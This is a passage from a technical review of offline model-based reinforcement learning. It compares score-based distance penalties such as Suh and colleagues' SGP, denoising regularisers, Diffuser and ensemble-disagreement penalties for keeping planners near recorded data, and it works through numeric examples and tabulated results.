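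Permenter and Yuan choose a schedule that keeps σ matched to the distance as sampling proceeds. An optimiser that also maximises reward does not guarantee this match, since it can be far from the data when σ is already small, or close when σ is still large. At the first D4RL level, σ = 0.2, the match is best about one unit from the data. Much further out, the network has to extrapolate to produce the gradient that is meant to correct the dynamics model's extrapolation.

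Very small noise levels make the score hard to learn even near the data. In the two-point example, the score changes sign at zero over a width of roughly σ². At σ = 0.01, it goes from about −10,000 to +10,000 within a few ten-thousandths of a unit. A network has trouble fitting such a steep change, and a dataset with many records has one wherever the nearest record changes. Suh and colleagues found in a one-dimensional test that the learned gradients were poor at small σ and good at 0.1 and 0.2, except far from the data.

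They also demonstrate the opposite error with a simulated vehicle that moves freely except in a circular pit, where it gets stuck. The dataset surrounds the pit but has no points inside it. When σ was too large, the learned score pointed towards the centre of the data, and so into the pit. With an intermediate σ, it pointed away from the pit.

Suh and colleagues usually find values between 0.05 and 0.3 suitable when the coordinates have been normalised. They suggest testing the learned score before any planning by following it without a reward to see whether the points end up at the data. This check is easy and worthwhile, but it covers only the region where the test points start, and a reward may push a plan elsewhere.

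### Does the network learn the records or the shape they lie on?

Researchers who build image generators use the term memorisation for what Suh and colleagues call data stability. A network that minimises the denoising loss exactly has the score of the blurred training set, and following that score leads back to training images. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) concludes that diffusion models can produce something new only because they don't minimise the loss perfectly.

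The alternative is for the network to learn the manifold, the smooth, lower-dimensional surface on which the data are assumed to lie. Its gradient would then point to the nearest place on that surface, whether or not the dataset has a record there. *When Scores Learn Geometry* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies this for the true data distribution, which is in effect an infinite dataset. As σ goes to zero, −σ² log p_σ(x) converges to half the squared distance from x to the manifold. The density of data along the manifold affects only terms that vanish in this limit.

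How small σ must be depends on the distances involved. Moving 0.1 away from the manifold adds about 0.005 to −σ² log p_σ at any small σ. Moving along the manifold to a place where data are ten times rarer adds about 0.092 at σ = 0.2 but only 0.0002 at σ = 0.01. At the start of a D4RL schedule, the penalty therefore partly measures how common a point is, and by the end it measures almost only distance.

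Li, Shen and colleagues assume that the data cover all of a smooth manifold without edges. A robot's recorded movements have edges where the behaviour policy stopped exploring, and contacts can create corners. The theorem does not cover these edges and corners, which are often where a planner most needs the penalty.

With finite data, a network seems to learn the shape of the data before it memorizes individual points. In *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Shen, Hsieh and He (2026) followed networks through training and found that the error in the manifold fell quickly while the networks still rarely copied training points. They also prove that, with N records, a roughly trained score can locate a k-dimensional manifold to within about N^(−β/k), where β measures the manifold's smoothness. The records are about N^(−1/k) apart. With a million records,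 k = 4 and β = 2, the error is about 0.001 and the spacing about 0.03, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof restricts the score to functions that behave like a squared distance to a smooth surface, so it does not show that an ordinary network will do as well.

A network starts to memorise later in training when it has more data. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, diffusion models were trained on small colour photographs, and the number of training steps before they began to copy the photographs grew roughly in proportion to the size of the training set. Stopping training before that point kept the generated images both new and realistic.

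Network size also matters. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained denoising networks on points from a star-shaped curve. A network with about 9.5 million parameters memorised 20 points almost exactly, but recovered the whole star when trained on 100,000. A network with about 146 parameters, trained on the same 100,000 points, learned a hexagon instead. They also found that a robot policy trained on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup replayed its recorded movements almost exactly, even when it was shown pictures of a cat and a dog. That policy generates actions from images and does not compute a distance penalty. But its training uses the same kind of denoising, and robot datasets are often this small.

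Suh and colleagues do not test whether their networks memorised individual records or learned the data's general shape. For D4RL they report 1,000 training iterations with batches of 2,048. That is about two million noisy examples, or roughly two passes through a typical dataset, which makes memorisation unlikely. Their learned penalty probably measures something closer to distance from the data's general shape, with some error left over from training.

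Memorising the data is less of a fault in a distance penalty than in an image generator. The Lipschitz bound on model error depends on the distance to a record, where the true outcome was observed. A penalty based on the manifold can be zero at a point far from every record, even though the bound allows a large error there. Generalising beyond the records helps when the dynamics model extends correctly along the same surface, since the planner can then use states between them. But if the network fills in the wrong surface, as the small network did with its hexagon, the penalty draws plans towards places with no data.

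## How are learned gradients used in planning?

A score network gives the direction from a single state-action pair back to the data. A plan contains many pairs, and the planner can choose only the actions, because the states follow from them. Score-Guided Planning (SGP), the algorithm of Suh and colleagues, uses the dynamics model to turn a correction to a state into corrections to the actions that led to it.

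### The SGP algorithm

SGP looks for the actions a₁, …, a_T that maximise

Σₜ [ r(sₜ, aₜ) + λσ² log p_σ(sₜ, aₜ) ], with sₜ₊₁ = f̂(sₜ, aₜ).

Up to a constant, σ² log p_σ is minus the squared smoothed distance, so this is the general objective r − λu with u = d_σ². The planner proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a guess for the actions and the largest noise level σ.
2. Run the dynamics model forward from the current state to predict the later states.
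3. Query the score network at every state-action pair in the plan.
4. Work out how the objective changes with each action, and move all the actions a small step in the direction that raises it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then lower σ and continue.

(The published pseudocode subtracts the gradient in step 4, which would lower the objective. The sign should be a plus.)

An action affects the objective through its own pair and through every later state. Let Sₜ be the slope of the bracketed term with respect to the state at step t,

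Sₜ = ∂r/∂sₜ + λσ² ∂log p_σ/∂sₜ,

and let Aₜ be the same expression for the action. The chain rule then gives the gradient for action j:

Aⱼ + Σ_{t>j} (∂sₜ/∂aⱼ)ᵀ Sₜ.

In a three-step plan where each action adds to the state, every ∂sₜ/∂aⱼ is 1. This example uses λ = 1 and a reward slope of 0.1 at every state, and ignores the action terms. If the second state lies on a record and the third lies 0.5 beyond its nearest record, S₂ is 0.1 and S₃ is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. The first action's gradient is S₂ + S₃ = −0.3 and the second's is S₃ = −0.4, so the planner lowers both actions, which moves the third state back toward its nearest record.

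Automatic differentiation software needs a number to differentiate, but the score network outputs only slopes. Suh and colleagues get a number by taking the dot product of each score and its state-action pair, treating the score as a constant. The derivative of that product is exactly the score term in the chain rule.

The factor ∂sₜ/∂aⱼ comes from the learned dynamics model, which can be wrong outside the data, so even an accurate score can change an action in the wrong direction there. The factor can also become very large. If every step multiplies a disturbance by 1.2, the first action's effect on the 60th state is about 39,000 times its effect on the second state, which makes a long plan hard to optimise.

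To control a robot, SGP carries out the first action of its plan, observes the new state and plans again, a scheme called model-predictive control. For the D4RL tasks, it planned five steps ahead using 50 updates, five at each of ten noise levels. Suh and colleagues report that each iteration takes one to two seconds to compute, which they consider an obstacle to real-time use.

### How far a reward can pull a plan

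When σ is small, a predicted reward with slope g pulls a plan a distance of g/λ away from a record. The table shows how that distance affects the reward and the model's error when g = 0.05. It uses the error bound from the earlier example, where the nearest record has an error of 0.05 and L = 2.

| λ | Distance from the record | Predicted gain in reward | Largest possible one-step error |
|---|---|---|---|
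| 0.01 | 5 | 0.25 | 10.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.15 |

The penalty therefore lets a plan leave the data but limits how far it can go. That limit is only as tight as the limit on g, the slope of the predicted reward, which includes any false reward created by model error. At λ = 0.1, a false slope of 5 could take the plan up to 50 units from the data.

The length of the plan also matters when the reward depends only on the final state. Suppose reaching a better final state requires all 60 states of a plan to move a distance D from the data. The objective counts the penalty 60 times and the reward once, so D settles at g/(60λ). A penalty weight that suits short plans can therefore be far too strict for long ones.

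Suh and colleagues varied the penalty weight λ for the simulated vehicle that gets stuck in a circular pit. With a low λ, the plan went into the pit. With a high λ, the predictions were accurate but the vehicle made little progress. Values between about 0.01 and 1 worked. As λ grows without limit, the reward stops mattering and the planner only imitates the data, which is useful when the data come from an expert.

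### The cart-pole and pixel tests

In the cart-pole test, the cost depended only on how far the final state was from an upright pole at rest. SGP kept its 60-step plan inside the region that the random training data covered and swung the pole up, while the planner without a penalty failed.

Suh and colleagues also tried penalising disagreement among six dynamics models, and replacing gradients with the cross-entropy method (CEM). CEM draws random plans, keeps the best few and draws the next batch around them. SGP converged faster than the alternatives and reached a much lower true cost. With the ensemble penalty, CEM eventually found better plans than gradient descent. They take this as a sign that the disagreement has local minima.

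The comparison puts CEM at a disadvantage because it drew only ten plans per round and kept four, which is very few for a search over 60 actions. The version of CEM that penalised distance also relied on the distance network that Suh and colleagues could not train well. The test shows that SGP works on this task, but it is weaker evidence of how SGP would compare with a well-resourced sampling planner.

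The pixel test has a much larger search space. A robot moves freely in a plane, and the planner sees it as a dot in a 32 × 32 greyscale image. Each action is also a 32 × 32 image, and the robot's actual movement is an average over its pixels, weighted by brightness. A 15-step plan therefore contains 15,360 numbers. Suh and colleagues trained the networks on 200,000 random transitions, set λ to 0.5 and ran each plan in the true system without replanning:

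| Method | Cost in the plan | Cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| SGP | 87.61 | 124.72 |
| Gradients, no penalty | 0.80 | 1862.06 |
| Gradients, ensemble penalty | 4031.54 | 1380.41 |
| CEM, ensemble penalty | 2244.72 | 2901.95 |

Without a penalty, the planner found a plan that it predicted would be almost perfect, but the plan's real cost was over 2,000 times the predicted cost. The cost function was partly at fault because it finds the robot's position by averaging over pixels. Two half-bright dots on either side of the goal would therefore count as a robot at the goal. The score penalty removes this loophole because no recorded image looks like that.

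The ensemble planners failed differently. Their plans were bad even according to the model, so the optimiser had got stuck before it could exploit the model's errors. SGP's achieved cost was 42% above its planned cost, a bigger gap than Suh and colleagues' "only slightly worse" suggests, but it was still the lowest achieved cost by a factor of 11.

This task also suits a score network unusually well. The true state and action have two coordinates each, so almost every direction in pixel space leads away from images that could occur. A network that has learned what a dot looks like can therefore correct most of the planner's mistakes. A task with complicated dynamics and many plausible images would be harder.

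### Penalising the denoising error

Boney, Di Palo and colleagues guided a planner with a denoising network before SGP, in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019). They trained a network g to remove noise from short windows of consecutive states and actions. The best possible denoiser returns m(x), the weighted average of the records, so its change to the input, g(x) − x, is σ² times the score.

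Boney and colleagues subtracted λ‖g(x) − x‖² from the reward and let the software differentiate through g. Because each plan gets a penalty value, the method also works with CEM. They found no benefit from passing the change g(x) − x directly to the actions, as SGP does.

However, the simpler penalty, the squared change that the denoiser makes to a point, can move points away from the data. With records at −1 and +1 and σ = 0.5, the score moves a point at 0.2 towards +1. The squared change is 0.22 at that point but zero at the midpoint 0, which the denoiser leaves unchanged because it is equally far from both records. A planner that minimises the squared change therefore moves any point within 0.33 of the midpoint to the midpoint, where there are no data.

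Boney and colleagues argue that a planner will not exploit a denoiser's errors because the network models the gradient explicitly. That argument fits the direct version better than the squared penalty they used, because a planner can lower the squared penalty by finding any input that the network leaves unchanged, whether or not it resembles the data.

The experiments still show a large benefit from the penalty. One used data from half a million simulated steps of a chemical reactor run by a conventional controller. The task was to raise production from 100 to 130 kmol per hour by planning the settings of three valves 30 hours ahead. Without the penalty, the planner moved the valves abruptly and the actual pressure exceeded its limit. With the penalty, production reached the target in about ten hours, much faster than under the conventional controller. Because the process has only three controls,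 the example shows that a planner can exploit model errors even in a small action space.

On HalfCheetah, they planned with an ensemble of dynamics models after 300 episodes of training:

| Optimiser | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 10,955 | 12,967 |
| Gradients (Adam) | failed | 12,796 |

The standard deviations are around 3,000, so the improvement for CEM is uncertain. The penalty's effect on the gradient-based planner is clear, since without it the planner's actions drove the simulator into unstable states. On the cart-pole, where the model was already accurate wherever the planner went, the penalty made no noticeable difference.

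When Boney and colleagues let the robot collect new data between episodes, it learned to run within a few episodes but stopped improving after about ten. They attribute the plateau at least partly to the penalty, which discourages exploration. This drawback does not apply to offline learners, which cannot explore.

### Generating the whole plan at once

Diffuser, from Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, has no separate dynamics model. It arranges all the states and actions of a plan in one array, fills the array with noise and removes the noise in stages. At each stage it:

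- predicts a slightly cleaner plan;
- shifts that plan along the gradient of a second network, which estimates the plan's total reward;
- adds a smaller amount of fresh noise;
- resets the first state to the robot's actual state.

The robot carries out the first action of the finished plan, then plans again. If the task is to reach a goal, Diffuser can drop the reward network and fix the final state as well as the current one, so that denoising fills in the route between them.

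Suh and colleagues work out how Diffuser relates to SGP. If the next state and the behaviour policy's action depend only on the present, the log probability of a trajectory is the sum of log p(aₜ | sₜ) for the actions, log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) for the transitions, and a term for the first state. SGP also includes the action term, but it enforces the transitions exactly through the dynamics model and adds log p(sₜ), which penalises rare states. Suppose only 1% of a driving dataset comes from a side road. Diffuser would not penalise a plan that starts on that road and follows it normally. SGP at a large σ would pull the plan towards roads with more data, although this effect weakens as σ shrinks.

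Because Diffuser treats physics as one more regularity in the data, it avoids the long chain of derivatives that can make SGP's gradients explode. But a strong reward gradient can then pull a planned state away from where the planned action really leads, just as it pulls an SGP plan away from the recorded data. *Diffusion Modulation via Environment Mechanism Modeling for Planning* (2026) addresses this by adding guidance from a learned transition model to the reward guidance at every denoising stage.

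Janner and colleagues tested Diffuser on three D4RL mazes with a reward only at the goal. It averaged 119.5, compared with 47.0 for IQL. MPPI, a sampling-based planner, averaged 16.2 even though it used the true dynamics. Model error cannot explain its low score, so keeping its plans near the data to improve accuracy would not have addressed the cause. When the goal changed in every episode, Diffuser scored 129.4 without retraining, while IQL's average fell to 16.9.

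Diffuser also stacked simulated blocks after training on 10,000 demonstrations. On a scale where 100 is a perfect stack, it averaged 54.4 over three versions of the task, compared with 8.1 for CQL. But when Janner and colleagues used Diffuser only as a dynamics model inside MPPI, it performed no better than random. Diffuser seems much better at proposing whole plans that resemble the data than at predicting the effects of arbitrary actions.

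Denoising a new plan from scratch for every action is slow. Janner and colleagues sped this up by adding a little noise to the previous plan and denoising the result. On one walking task, this cut the number of denoising steps to a tenth with little loss in performance.

A small enough system doesn't need a score network. *Behavioral Score Diffusion* (2026) computes scores for whole trajectories directly from the recorded ones, giving more weight to those that are similar. On four simulated vehicles with three to six state coordinates, it earned 98.5% of the average reward of a diffusion planner that had a dynamics model. It clearly beat retrieving the nearest recorded trajectory, so the averaging and denoising improved on replay alone. Adapting the width of the weighting gave worse results than keeping it fixed, so changing σ during planning does not always help.

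### Restricting what the search can propose

Several planners from 2026 use the data to shape the candidate plans rather than the objective. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) starts from a policy that generates actions by denoising. The planner searches over the policy's input noise, the policy turns each noise sample into a sequence of actions, and a world model predicts how close that sequence comes to the goal. Ordinary search over actions failed on the paper's small human-collected datasets, probably because it optimised for futures that the world model had hallucinated.

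*Skill-JEPA* (2026) learns a compressed action space in which a planner's initial random guesses resemble recorded behaviour. Its theorem bounds the error in the planner's ranking of these initial guesses over a single prediction step. The bound no longer applies directly once the planner starts to favour high-scoring guesses, when model exploitation also becomes likely. SGP's penalty, by contrast, acts at every update. *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) also constrains the planner during the search, by anchoring the search policy to the region where its value function is reliable.

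A good starting point can improve gradient-based planning without any measure of data density. In *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, Pham and Bera (2026) start the planner from a learned proposal and add a penalty when the predicted final latent decodes to something other than the goal. With the world model LeWM, mean success over four tasks rose from 77.5% with CEM to 94.8%. The penalty discourages plans whose final latent is numerically close to the goal's but represents something else. It would not penalize an unfamiliar state halfway through the plan.

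### Correcting a finished policy

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CDSA*, apply learned scores after training has finished. Their method takes the action a₀ that an existing policy proposes and replaces it with

a = a₀ + K₁a₁ + K₂a₂,

where a₁ is the action part of the score. To get a₂, the algorithm moves the current state along the state part of the score and asks an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the action linking two states, how to get there.

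Suppose a policy proposes the action 0.7 in a state where the recorded actions are −1 and +1. With σ = 0.5 and K₂ = 0, setting K₁ to σ² moves the action to 0.993, and setting it to σ²/2 moves the action to 0.85. The correction doesn't use rewards or Q values, so it moves 0.7 by the same amount whether that action was an error or a real improvement on the recorded actions.

The state correction can change the action even when the state already lies at a peak of the density. The state score is zero there, so a₂ becomes the action that keeps the robot where it is. For an arm holding a weight, that action is a substantial torque, and the formula adds K₂ times this torque to an action that may already have been right.

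Liu and colleagues added CDSA to policies trained with IQL and POR, another offline algorithm. CDSA needed 10,000 training steps, compared with a million for the policies, and raised average scores on locomotion and AntMaze. The largest gain in AntMaze success was 40.5%, and the best results were in the simpler mazes. This makes CDSA a convenient fix for a policy that occasionally strays from the training data, but it cannot correct a policy that already prefers a poor action in the data because its value was overestimated.

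### Changing the model instead of the plan

All these methods leave the model inaccurate away from the data. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025) instead tried two ways to reduce this inaccuracy in DINO-WM, a world model that predicts image features.

Online World Modeling runs the planner, carries out its actions in a simulator and trains the model on the states that result. This requires new trials, which offline learning does not allow. Adversarial World Modeling uses only the existing dataset. It shifts each recorded latent and action slightly in the direction that most increases the prediction error, then trains the model to predict the recorded next state from the shifted inputs.

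The table gives success rates in per cent over 50 test trajectories. The first three columns of results use gradient-based planning.

| Task | Original model | Online | Adversarial | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Maze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Two rooms with a door | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Two-jointed arm | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |

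Training on the planner's own trajectories helped only in the maze. On the block task, it reduced the model's error on planned trajectories relative to its error on expert ones, but success stayed at 76%, so unfamiliar inputs were apparently not what limited the planner's success there. Adversarial training smoothed the planning objective, which had many poor local minima, and helped on all four tasks. With it, gradient-based planning matched or beat CEM on each task in about a tenth of the time or less.

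Smoothing trains the model to predict the same next state when an action is nudged, even though the real next state would differ slightly. This makes the model less sensitive to its inputs than the real system is. Parthasarathy and colleagues found that large nudges to the image latents could hurt performance badly. Because the nudges stay close to the recorded data, the method also does little for plans that go far from it. A distance penalty could help with those plans, but none of these runs included one.

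A planner can also learn to handle a bad objective. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a network takes the current plan, its predicted value and the gradient as input, and outputs a better plan that need not follow the gradient. The network trains against the same frozen world model, so it can learn to avoid that model's local minima, but this training provides no evidence about where the model is wrong.

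That evidence could come from people. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) shows pairs of imagined trajectories, starting from states where an ensemble of models disagrees, and asks which is more physically realistic. The answers train the dynamics model directly. Because the question is about realism, a trajectory that passes through a wall loses even if it reaches the goal sooner. On 10 × 10 mazes, 1,600 answers raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the starting states were random. A program that knew the true dynamics supplied the answers, so the results don't show the effect of human mistakes. Each answer also carries little information. A model trained from scratch needed about a million comparisons to match one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions.

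## How does distance compare with disagreement among an ensemble?

Distance to the data depends only on where the recorded points are, whereas ensemble disagreement depends on what several trained networks predict. Disagreement can therefore be low far from the data if the networks extrapolate in the same way, which is useful when they are right and dangerous when they are wrong. It can also be high close to the data if the dynamics there are hard to learn.

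### What an ensemble measures

An ensemble is a set of networks with the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Where records are plentiful, the networks learn to make similar predictions. Elsewhere their predictions can differ, and this spread serves as the uncertainty u. In model-based offline learning, each network i usually outputs a mean prediction μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for the noise around it.

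Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare several penalties built from these outputs, including:

- the largest predicted noise, max σᵢ, which MOPO, the algorithm of Yu and colleagues, subtracts from the reward;
- the largest difference between two mean predictions, max ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖, from MOReL, a method that Kidambi and colleagues published in the same year;
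- the ensemble standard deviation, the square root of the average σᵢ² plus the variance of the means.

MOReL's original design uses a hard limit. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the simulated episode ends in a state with a large negative reward.

MOPO's formula never compares the networks with one another, although researchers often describe the method as penalising disagreement. The table shows the value of each penalty when three networks each predict a single number.

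| Situation | Means | Each σᵢ | MOPO | MOReL | Ensemble standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random outcome, plenty of data | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unfamiliar input, different predictions | 1, 1.2, 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| Unfamiliar input, same wrong prediction (true value 3) | 1, 1, 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

MOPO's penalty is highest in the first row, where all the uncertainty is aleatoric and should not be penalized. This matters less on the D4RL locomotion tasks, because their simulators are deterministic and the predicted noise mostly reflects how badly the network fits the data. In the last row, all three penalties are low even though the prediction is wrong by 2.

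### Taking the lowest of several Q estimates

SAC-N and EDAC, two methods from An and colleagues (2021), apply ensembles to Q functions. They train N Q networks and use the lowest estimate in the target:

y = r + γ minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, a′).

In the five-action example, suppose three networks estimate the value of the overestimated action D as 13, 9 and 5, and the value of the best action A as 9.4, 9.5 and 9.6. The lowest estimates are 5 for D and 9.4 for A, so the policy picks A. If all three networks estimate 13 for D, its lowest estimate is also 13 and the policy still picks D.

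Taking the minimum works like subtracting λu from the mean. If the estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation u, the lowest is on average 0.56u below the mean for two networks, 1.54u for ten and 2.51u for a hundred. The number of networks therefore sets λ, but λ grows so slowly that raising it to 3 takes more than 400 networks. EDAC needs fewer networks because it increases u by making them differ more. *Dynamic Uncertainty Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that some datasets still require a large ensemble.

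### When the networks share a mistake

Suh and colleagues tested for this failure with the simulated vehicle and the circular pit. Every record comes from outside the pit, where the next position is the current position plus the action, so all the networks learn that rule and extend it across the pit. They hardly disagree there, so the planner with an ensemble penalty sends the vehicle straight into the pit, where it gets stuck. SGP steers the vehicle around the pit to the goal.

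SGP also enters the pit if λ is too low, but a larger λ would probably not have fixed the ensemble planner. Suppose the detour reduces reward by 2 units, and the straight route spends ten steps in the pit with a disagreement of 0.001 at each. The planner would choose the detour only if λ were above 200. At that weight, a disagreement of 0.01 in a well-covered area would add a penalty of 2 units per step, so the planner would also avoid places where the model is accurate. Adding more networks of the same design would not help either, since they would probably learn the same rule.

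However, the dataset would be identical if the pit were solid ground, in which case the ensemble's route would be correct and SGP's detour unnecessary. Suh and colleagues call extrapolation a double-edged sword and list SGP's reluctance to extrapolate among its limitations. The experiment shows that the networks in an ensemble can agree on a wrong prediction, but it doesn't measure how often this happens, because the pit was placed exactly where the data are missing.

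### Minima away from the data

Suh and colleagues also argue that disagreement is a poor guide for gradient-based search, because it can have local minima far from any record. Suppose the only record is at x = 0 and the predictions of two networks differ by x(1 − x). The squared disagreement is x²(1 − x)², which is zero at the record and also at x = 1, where there are no data but the two predictions happen to agree. Gradient descent on this penalty moves a point at 0.3 to the record, but it moves a point at 0.7 to 1. The squared distance to the record has only one minimum, at the record.

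If the networks have several outputs, their disagreement is zero only where all the outputs match. A cart-pole model has five inputs (four state coordinates and one action) and four outputs, so setting two networks equal gives four equations in five unknowns. The solutions, if any, usually form curves, which can run far from the data. A third network adds four more equations, which makes exact agreement away from the data unlikely, though the disagreement can still have minima above zero. This fits the warning from Suh and colleagues that small ensembles are especially prone to the problem.

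A sampling planner is less affected by narrow minima because it compares plans spread over an area, while a gradient method follows the local slope. This explanation fits the cart-pole results, where sampling eventually beat gradients under the ensemble penalty. In the pixel task, sampling did worse than gradients, probably because the search space was large. Sampling also used an ensemble of only five networks there instead of ten, because the computer ran out of memory. Suh and colleagues plotted the minima only in a one-dimensional example, so their presence in the larger tasks remains a plausible inference.

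### DARL's test of dropout and ensembles

Nearest-neighbour distance can also guide the training of a Q function. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *DARL*, propose the score

U = l log R,

where R is the distance from a state-action pair to its k-th nearest record and l is the number of coordinates. If a ball of radius R holds k of the m records, the density there is roughly k/m divided by the ball's volume, which is proportional to Rˡ. U is the negative log of this density, up to a constant.

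To speed up the search, an untrained random network first compresses each state-action pair to fewer than ten numbers. Zhang and colleagues limit how much the network's layers can distort distances and cite a proof that the output then approximately preserves them, but the proof covers only layers that keep the number of coordinates the same. Any continuous function from HalfCheetah's 23 coordinates to nine numbers gives some distant points the same output, so a pair far from the data can still have a small compressed distance to it.

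One experiment compared the score with three other estimators on a small task where an agent moves along a line. The 20,000 recorded actions were all close to −1 or +1.

- Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network and measures how much its output varies, gave similar uncertainty almost everywhere.
- The ensemble recognised unfamiliar states but misjudged unfamiliar actions.
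- A variational autoencoder, a generative model of the data, recognised actions beyond ±1.1 as unfamiliar but missed the gap between −0.9 and 0.9.
- The nearest-neighbour score was low near the data and high elsewhere, including in the gap.

The test favours the nearest-neighbour score because an uncertainty estimate counts as good if it rises with distance from the data. In this task the next position is the old position plus the action, so networks trained to predict it could be accurate throughout the gap. If they are, low uncertainty there is correct.

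A second test, on two Hopper datasets, has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to the recorded actions and checked whether each estimator's uncertainty rose. Dropout's uncertainty barely changed, the ensemble failed to detect small changes, and the nearest-neighbour score detected noise with a standard deviation of only 0.1. The test did not measure whether a model's predictions were worse for the altered actions.

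The results are also hard to compare because each method's uncertainty is divided by its value at the smallest noise level. When the uncertainty is the logarithm of a distance, this ratio depends on the unit of distance. For example, the logarithms of 2 and 1.1 have a ratio of 7.3, but if the unit is ten times smaller, the distances become 20 and 11 and the ratio falls to 1.2.

DARL uses the score U to set how far it lowers a Q target. Several critics each predict a set of quantiles for the total future reward instead of a single average. The algorithm pools and sorts these values, drops some of the highest and averages the rest. The number dropped rises with U, within a fixed minimum and maximum. Suppose the pooled values are 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 13 and 16, with an average of 8. Dropping the top two lowers the average to about 6.4, and dropping the top five lowers it to 4.8.

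In DARL, the distance determines how many values to drop, but how much this lowers the estimate depends on how spread out the values are. If every critic gives 13 for every quantile, dropping half of them doesn't change the estimate. DARL can therefore fail in the same way as an ensemble when its critics share an overestimate. Its policy also has a separate term that pulls it towards the recorded actions, as in TD3+BC, so we can't tell from DARL's returns how much the distance score contributes.

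### The case for disagreement

A penalty on ensemble disagreement can allow extrapolation that a distance penalty would discourage. If the true system is linear and all the networks learn the linear rule, their predictions agree far from the data and a plan can safely go there. Yu and colleagues wanted this flexibility in MOPO, whose penalty depends on the estimated error and so does not treat all out-of-distribution state-action pairs alike.

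Disagreement can also be high close to the data. In the example of a robot finger approaching a box, the networks may predict contact at slightly different finger positions. Their predictions then differ near the point of contact even if a record is only a millimetre away and a distance penalty would be almost zero.

Ensemble disagreement also doesn't require anyone to decide how much a difference in state should count relative to a difference in action, because the networks learn which inputs affect the outcome. Someone still has to decide how to weight metres against radians when comparing two predicted states, but this is a smaller choice.

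### How well ensemble penalties track real errors

Lu and colleagues measured the correlation between ensemble penalties and true prediction error in two tests. For the transfer test, they trained models on one D4RL dataset and evaluated them on data that other policies had collected in the same environment. For the exploitation test, they trained policies inside the model without any penalty and selected those whose returns the model overestimated most. They then replayed each of the model's steps in the real simulator to find the error. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the penalty orders the inputs exactly by error.

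| Penalty | HalfCheetah, transfer | HalfCheetah, exploitation | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| MOReL | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one network from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The three leading penalties clearly contain information about error, and the simple standard deviation is best or tied for best throughout. But on HalfCheetah, all three get noticeably worse on the inputs that an exploiting policy chooses, which are the inputs the penalty is meant to handle.

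A penalty can have a serious weakness even when its rank correlation with error is high. Suppose it ranks 99% of inputs correctly but gives its lowest values to the 1% with the largest errors. The correlation is still about 0.94, yet an optimiser may select inputs from that 1%. The pit is a failure of this kind.

Lu and colleagues also found that uncertainty correlated more closely with model error than with distance from the data, and that it could be low for points far from the data. That is encouraging if the aim is to penalise error. But it doesn't show that disagreement predicts error better than distance does, and none of the penalties in the table measures distance to the data.

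Results depend on the settings as well as the penalty formula. Lu and colleagues usually got better results from longer simulated trajectories combined with larger penalties. Using a single setting for all environments, they improved on an earlier method's individually tuned results by 43%. So when a distance method beats MOPO run with MOPO's original settings, the difference may partly reflect poor tuning of MOPO.

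### Recent verdicts

*UNIQ* (2026) treats ensemble variance as a reliable sign of epistemic uncertainty in unseen regions. It also notes that the scale of this variance depends on the task, so a disagreement of 0.1 may be negligible in one task and large in another. UNIQ therefore uses conformal calibration to put disagreement on a common scale before lowering the value estimates. This calibration relies on recorded data, so it can't reveal an error that all the networks share where there are no records.

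*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) treats ensemble variance as a practical substitute for the theoretical penalty, though it mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The paper's own method has no explicit penalty. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) detects unfamiliar actions with a diffusion model and compares it, in a toy example, with an ensemble of five identically designed networks.

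*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses MOPO's formula because it is easy to implement, scales well and, according to earlier studies, gives better-calibrated estimates than the alternatives. The paper compares optimistic policies, which favour predicted reward, with cautious ones, which favour low uncertainty, after both have had 100,000 steps of further training in the real environment. Averaged over four datasets, the cautious policies scored higher when the task stayed the same (86.2 against 57.2), but the optimistic ones scored higher when gravity, friction and the reward changed (68.2 against 33.8). Purely offline learners get no such further training, but the reversal suggests that the right amount of caution depends on the task the policy will face as well as on the quality of the uncertainty estimate.

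### Designs that combine the two

MOPO's objective can use any uncertainty estimate, and Tennenholtz and Mannor use their curved latent distance for the estimate. They average that distance over several decoders, so their penalty is partly an ensemble method.

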